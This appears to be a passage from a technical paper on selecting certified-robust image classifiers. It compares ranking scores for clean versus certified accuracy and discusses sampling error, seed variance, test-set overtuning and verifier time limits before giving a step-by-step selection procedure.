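The choice of baseline determines which of the two models scores better. Each extra point of clean error is a larger relative increase over the ordinary network's clean error of 8.73% than over the IBP network's 24.74%.

With β equal to $K_0/E_0$, the formula simplifies to

$$R_{\mathrm{net}} = \frac{(E_0+K_0)-(E+K)}{2E_0}.$$

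Although this setting refers to the baseline, the baseline now shifts and rescales every score in the same way, so it does not affect the ranking. The order depends only on $E + K$, the sum of the two errors.

Chebyshev scalarisation has a similar problem when the targets are the best values in the set. Suppose a developer adds the MTL-IBP model with 51.87% clean and 35.74% certified accuracy to models A to E. The certified target rises from 35.35% to 35.74%. With equal weights, the larger of D's two shortfalls is now 1.25 points and the larger of C's is still 1.13, so adding a model that is not chosen changes the choice from D to C. Hypervolume has the same problem when its reference point comes from the models under comparison.

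### Where the properties conflict

A constant classifier can reach any ACR or ART score if the radius has no cap. A cap prevents this, but the ranking of models then depends on where the cap is set. An average over perturbation sizes therefore needs a stated range, and only knowledge of likely attackers can justify that range.

**Dominance and double counting.** Removing the second count from ART means replacing normalised ACR with $m$. The result is $\sqrt{C m}$, the square root of normalised ACR, which ranks models exactly as ACR does. In the same way, the geometric mean of clean accuracy and the share of correct answers that are certified, $R/C$, ranks models by certified accuracy alone. More generally, take a score of the form

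$$C^{a}\left(\frac{R}{C}\right)^{b} = C^{\,a-b}R^{\,b},$$

with positive $a$ and $b$. If $a$ is less than $b$, the score can fall when clean accuracy rises, so a dominated model can win. If $a$ equals $b$, clean accuracy has no effect beyond its effect on $R$. A gain in clean accuracy with no change in certified accuracy raises the score only if $a$ is greater than $b$, which means counting clean accuracy more than once. Developers who want that gain to matter have to accept some double counting and should state how much.

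**Selecting every model and expected accuracy.** If a user's preference is expressed as the probability that an input is under attack, the expected share of correct answers is a weighted sum of the two accuracies, which never selects D. A user who wants D must care about something other than the average, such as a guarantee for each input or a minimum accuracy. Chebyshev scalarisation with targets of 100% for both accuracies scores each model independently of the others and can select D, but only if the weight on clean accuracy is between 0.592 and 0.595. Few users could state a preference that precisely before seeing the results. The method can also give a model the same score as one that dominates it, because it counts only the larger weighted shortfall from the targets.

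### The scores against the properties

The table compares the scores on these properties, where $R$ is certified accuracy unless otherwise noted. It omits sensitivity to the cap or the perturbation size, because changing these can reorder the models under every score except uncapped ACR. For uncapped ACR, the noise level and budget set the range. The last row is a selection rule, not a score. It does not rank models below the floor, and it assumes that clean accuracy breaks ties in certified accuracy.

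| Score | Dominating model scores higher | Constant classifier scores low | Unit of radius does not matter | Clean accuracy counts once | Can select every front model | Preference is explicit | Other models do not affect the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R/C$ | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Certified accuracy at one size | or ties | yes | yes | yes | no | size only | yes |
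| ACR, no cap | or ties | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| ART, with a cap | yes, unless ACR is zero | yes | yes | no | no | cap only | yes |
| Weighted sum of $C$ and $R$ | yes | yes | not if $R$ is an ACR | no, but with a reason | no | yes | yes |
| Harmonic mean of $C$ and $R$ | yes, unless $R$ is zero | yes | not if $R$ is an ACR | no | no | only with a stated β | yes |
| Net error reduction, β = 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | partly | no |
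| Chebyshev, targets from the set | or ties | yes | not if $R$ is an ACR | no | yes | yes | no |
| Accuracy floor, then highest $R$ | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

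## How far the measured front can be trusted

The rules above treat each model's two accuracies as exact, but several choices among models A to E depend on a few dozen test images. Chance shifts each point on the measured front. Choosing models by their test results makes the front too high, and poor tuning or a limit on verification time makes it too low.

### Under-tuned methods

A front contains the best models somebody found, and a method may be able to produce much better ones. The paper that introduced CROWN-IBP reported 71.52% clean and 53.97% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues found a CROWN-IBP model with 76.78% clean and 59.86% certified accuracy. The table shows similar comparisons, giving clean and then certified accuracy in per cent. The last column contains the models that Kaulen and colleagues matched against those of Mao and colleagues.

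| Benchmark | Method | Earlier paper | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 66.84 / 52.85 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.94 / 34.97 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
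| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 53.35 / 35.44 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 28.85 / 20.46 | 30.58 / 20.96 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 37.56 / 26.09 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

Some of the gain over the original CROWN-IBP result comes from a different network design and newer training techniques rather than from tuning. The comparison with Mao and colleagues is cleaner because both groups used the same design and techniques. The gain there is 8.7 points in clean accuracy and 3.8 points in certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues tuned for certified accuracy alone, which could explain their lower clean accuracy but not their lower certified accuracy.

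Kaulen and colleagues retrained models with the published settings in their own software and got close to the published results for most methods, so the software is unlikely to explain why the older methods improved. They attribute much of that improvement to gradually shifting from the clean loss to the interval loss early in training, a step recent papers had dropped.

On Tiny ImageNet, tuning changed the comparison between methods. In the original papers, the MTL-IBP model dominates the SABR model, leading by 8.7 points in clean accuracy and 5.6 points in certified accuracy. In the last column of the table, neither model dominates the other.

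Mao and colleagues had found a year earlier that newer methods' lead over IBP shrank after tuning. The effect was clearest at large perturbation sizes. On MNIST at 0.3, IBP's certified error (the share of images without a certificate) was 8.15% higher than the best newer method's in the published results, but 2.48% higher after tuning. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP fell from 0.47 to 0.13 points of certified accuracy. At 2/255 it fell only from 10.4 to 8.4 points, so most of the advantage there is real.

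Even that careful benchmark left CROWN-IBP under-tuned. At 2/255, MTL-IBP leads CROWN-IBP in certified accuracy by 9.3 points in the original papers, 7.3 in the results of Mao and colleagues and 3.6 in those of Kaulen and colleagues. The lead may shrink further with more tuning, because the hypervolume of the CROWN-IBP front grew by 2.9% in the last 25 trials of each search, up from 1.1% in the 25 before.

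### Sampling error and paired comparison

If a model's true certified accuracy is $p$, the value measured on $n$ images has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is about 0.48 points at 35% on 10,000 images, or six times model A's eight-image lead over B.

Treating the two measurements as independent would overstate the uncertainty, because both models face the same images. A paired comparison uses only the images on which they differ. If A alone certifies $b$ images and B alone certifies $c$, A's lead is $b - c$ images, and its standard error is about $\sqrt{b+c}$ when the models are close. If A and B disagree on only eight images, all in A's favour, two equally good models would produce a result this one-sided less than 1% of the time. If they disagree on 1,000 images and A wins 504 of them, A's lead is still eight images, but a lead that small could easily arise by chance.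 The published accuracies can't distinguish these cases because they show only the size of the lead.

Mao and colleagues counted how many of their six certified models at 8/255 certify each CIFAR-10 test image. They found 5,206 images that none of the models certifies and 2,268 that all six certify. If the models failed independently, those counts would be about 766 and 18. The full set of counts implies that two of the models differ on about 1,120 images on average. The standard error of one model's lead over another is therefore roughly 33 images, or 0.33 percentage points, half of what it would be if each model were tested on its own independent sample.

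By that estimate, A's leads in certified accuracy over B (8 images) and C (39) could easily be chance, while its leads over D (86) and E (109) are 2.6 and 3.3 standard errors and probably real. No neighbouring pair on the front differs by more than 1.4 standard errors in certified accuracy. In clean accuracy, B gets 320 more images right than A, a difference of over four standard errors even without pairing. B is therefore a safer choice than A for almost any user, since it is clearly better in clean accuracy and may be no worse in certified accuracy.

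The estimate comes from models trained by six different methods. C and E are both SABR models, so they may fail on more of the same images than models trained by different methods do, which would make a small lead of one over the other more reliable. Anyone can check this by running both on the test set, if they are among the 145 networks that Kaulen and colleagues released.

### Training seeds

Sampling error concerns how a finished network would do on new images. Retraining with the same settings but a different random seed gives a network with different accuracies. The table gives the certified accuracy of the six methods of Mao and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, first from their main results and then averaged over three seeds. TAPS uses interval bounds for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest, and STAPS combines this with SABR's small box.

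| Method | Main result (%) | Mean of three seeds (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 35.41 | 35.23 | 0.18 |
| SABR | 35.34 | 34.97 | 0.62 |
| IBP | 35.28 | 34.99 | 0.28 |
| TAPS | 35.25 | 34.89 | 0.40 |
| STAPS | 35.11 | 35.32 | 0.25 |
| CROWN-IBP | 32.59 | 32.49 | 0.18 |

STAPS ranks fifth in the main results but first by average. The ranking by average is also uncertain, because the top five are within 0.43 points of each other and three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

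Mao and colleagues used one fixed seed for every experiment to keep the comparison fair, but their tuning probably favoured settings that suited that seed. Across all five benchmarks, their main result is higher than the three-seed average in 23 of 30 cases (counted from their tables). They note that earlier papers trained with three seeds and reported only the best, which adds about 0.85 standard deviations on average.

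Kaulen and colleagues trained each setting once during their search. When they retrained the settings on their 2/255 fronts with three seeds, some dominated others on average, so the points no longer formed a front. They explain that luck in a single run can put a setting on the front or keep a better one off it. Training every candidate several times would reduce the problem, but they judged that it would take too much computation. Their rule of ignoring differences below half a point helps, but Mao and colleagues report some larger standard deviations, such as 0.62 for SABR above and 0.68 for IBP at 2/255.

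Variation between training seeds matters less to a developer who deploys B itself, because any effect of its seed is already part of the trained network. It does matter to a developer who plans to retrain with B's settings on other data, and to a researcher comparing methods. With a standard deviation of 0.3 points between runs, establishing a true lead of 0.08 points would take more than 100 runs of each setting.

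### Choosing on the test set

Kaulen and colleagues tuned their settings on the test set, a common practice they call "clearly problematic". Mao and colleagues did the same. Measured accuracy is true accuracy plus a chance error, so a search that keeps the highest measurements tends to keep models whose errors are positive.

The size of the effect depends on how many models compete and how much their errors differ. The highest of 300 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean. The paired estimate above implies that each model's own share of the sampling error is about 0.24 points, so the best of 300 equally good models would look about 0.7 points better than it is. Real candidates are not equally good, which reduces the bias. The bias is far too small to explain the gains for CROWN-IBP at 2/255, but large enough to produce any of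 the gaps between neighbours among A to E.

Kaulen and colleagues repeated their search on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the training images held out for tuning, then measured the resulting models on the test set. The fronts tuned on the test set strictly dominated the new ones for every method at 2/255, and almost everywhere at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well certified training generalises.

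Some of that gap may also come from training on less data. Holding out 20% leaves 40,000 images for training instead of 50,000, and a network trained on fewer images usually does worse. Kaulen and colleagues do not separate the two effects. One could do so by retraining on all 50,000 images with the settings chosen on the held-out images, then testing once.

An inflated score leads to a bad choice only if it changes which model wins. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed large collections of tuning runs with both validation and test results. They define overtuning as the loss from ending with a setting that does worse on test data than an earlier leader in the same search. Among runs where tuning had helped noticeably at some point, about 60% showed no overtuning. In about 10%, the final choice was worse than the first setting tried.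 They warn mainly about small datasets, and cite a study of Kaggle competitions that found little overfitting despite repeated tests on the same public data. With 10,000 images, the harm to a developer's choice is therefore probably modest, even where the reported accuracy is too high.

Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) show in *Mind the Gap* that a model on the front for the tuning data can be dominated on the test data, a problem that does not arise with a single winner. Dropping such models after seeing the test results overstates the front, because a user who had only the tuning results could have picked one of them. The paper proposes computing two fronts from the chosen models, an optimistic one from those that do best on the test data and a pessimistic one from those that do worst.

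In their example, they tuned the precision and recall of a random forest on a small set of credit records. After 500 settings, the front had a hypervolume of 0.656 on the tuning data. On the test data, it was 0.638 by the optimistic measure and 0.572 by the pessimistic one. The pessimistic value was 0.606 after 200 settings, so the longer search improved the tuning score but made the worst outcome for a user worse. The effect should be smaller on a benchmark with 10,000 test images.

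### Verifiers and time limits

The time limit on verification may prevent more certificates for some models than for others. At 2/255, the MTL-IBP model of Mao and colleagues has 64.41% certified and 67.69% attacked accuracy, so 328 test images are undecided, compared with 11 for their IBP model. At 8/255, MTL-IBP has 61 undecided images and IBP has 20. Model A comes from IBP and B from MTL-IBP, so B probably has more undecided images, and a longer time limit could erase A's lead of eight.

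The choice among the best verifiers matters little. Mao and colleagues found that two of them, MN-BaB and OVAL, disagreed on 15 of the 10,000 images at 2/255 and on 9 at 8/255. Hardware can also affect the results. Mao and colleagues verified their 8/255 models on an older consumer graphics card (an RTX 2080 Ti), while Kaulen and colleagues used data-centre processors (H100s), which do far more work in the 1,000 seconds per image that both groups allowed. A difference of a few images between the two papers is therefore weak evidence of a difference between the models.

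Kaulen and colleagues report that cutting the verification time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds preserved the CIFAR-10 fronts, although in their appendix they claim only that it recovered most of the settings on them. At 2/255, total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. They describe the saving as more than tenfold, but in these examples it is about sixfold and sevenfold. Tiny ImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds, which roughly halved the total time. Longer limits raise the certified accuracies but change little about which models are on the front, so a short limit is adequate for choosing a model, and a long one is useful for reporting its final certified accuracy.

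The quick verification methods used during the search can rank models very differently from complete verification. The table gives the certified accuracy (%) of three 2/255 models from Mao and colleagues under each kind of verification.

| Training method | Interval bounds | CROWN-IBP bounds | Complete verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 |
| SABR | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 |
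| MTL-IBP | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 |

The order reverses between the first column and the last. Kaulen and colleagues avoid the worst of this by searching within one method at a time and by adding a third quick method with tighter bounds. They then used a rank correlation to measure how well the quick and complete results agree on the order of the models on each front. The correlation is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, and it averages 0.76 over twelve fronts. It is 1.0 for IBP and CROWN-IBP at 8/255, but only 0.33 for MTL-IBP at 2/255. One front has just two models, and without it the average is 0.74.

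These correlations cover only models that quick verification had already put on a front, not those it wrongly rejected, which are most likely to exist for MTL-IBP and SABR at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues argue that the method must capture the important differences, because the resulting fronts beat earlier results. That is good evidence that the search works, but it could still have missed models that belong on the front.

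Operators who need a certificate for each incoming picture within a second cannot wait for a complete verifier, so they should use quick verification for the final choice too. Under quick verification, the IBP model in the table certifies 31 percentage points more of the pictures than the MTL-IBP model, although its clean accuracy is 11 points lower.

### A selection procedure

A developer can guard against each of these errors in turn. The numbers assume CIFAR-10.

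1. Fix the perturbation size, the accuracy floor, the verifier and its time limit before training anything.
2. Set aside 10,000 of the 50,000 training images, half for tuning and half for the final selection, and leave the test set alone.
3. Give every method the same number of trials over wide ranges, include the best published settings among them, and continue until the front stops growing. This protects against under-tuning.
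4. Search with quick verification, then run complete verification with a 100-second limit on the models near the front as well as those on it. A near miss under quick verification may be a better model.
5. If the aim is to compare methods, or if the chosen settings will later train other networks, retrain the shortlisted settings with at least three seeds and use the averages.
6. Measure the shortlist on the selection images. Reject models that do not clear the floor by a margin for sampling error, and compare the rest image by image.
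7. Run the chosen model once on the test set with the full time limit. Report both accuracies with their standard errors, the number of undecided images, the hardware and the size of the search.

In step 6, a lead smaller than about $2\sqrt{b+c}$ images counts as a tie, which should go to the model with higher clean accuracy. With 5,000 selection images and the disagreement rate estimated above, that threshold is about 47 images, or nearly one percentage point of certified accuracy, so many shortlists will end in ties. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* describes Pareto testing, which gives the floor check a formal error guarantee.

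A developer with less computing time should shorten the verification time limit before reducing the number of trials. Kaulen and colleagues found that 50 trials per seed usually came close to the full front, but some important improvements appeared only after 75.
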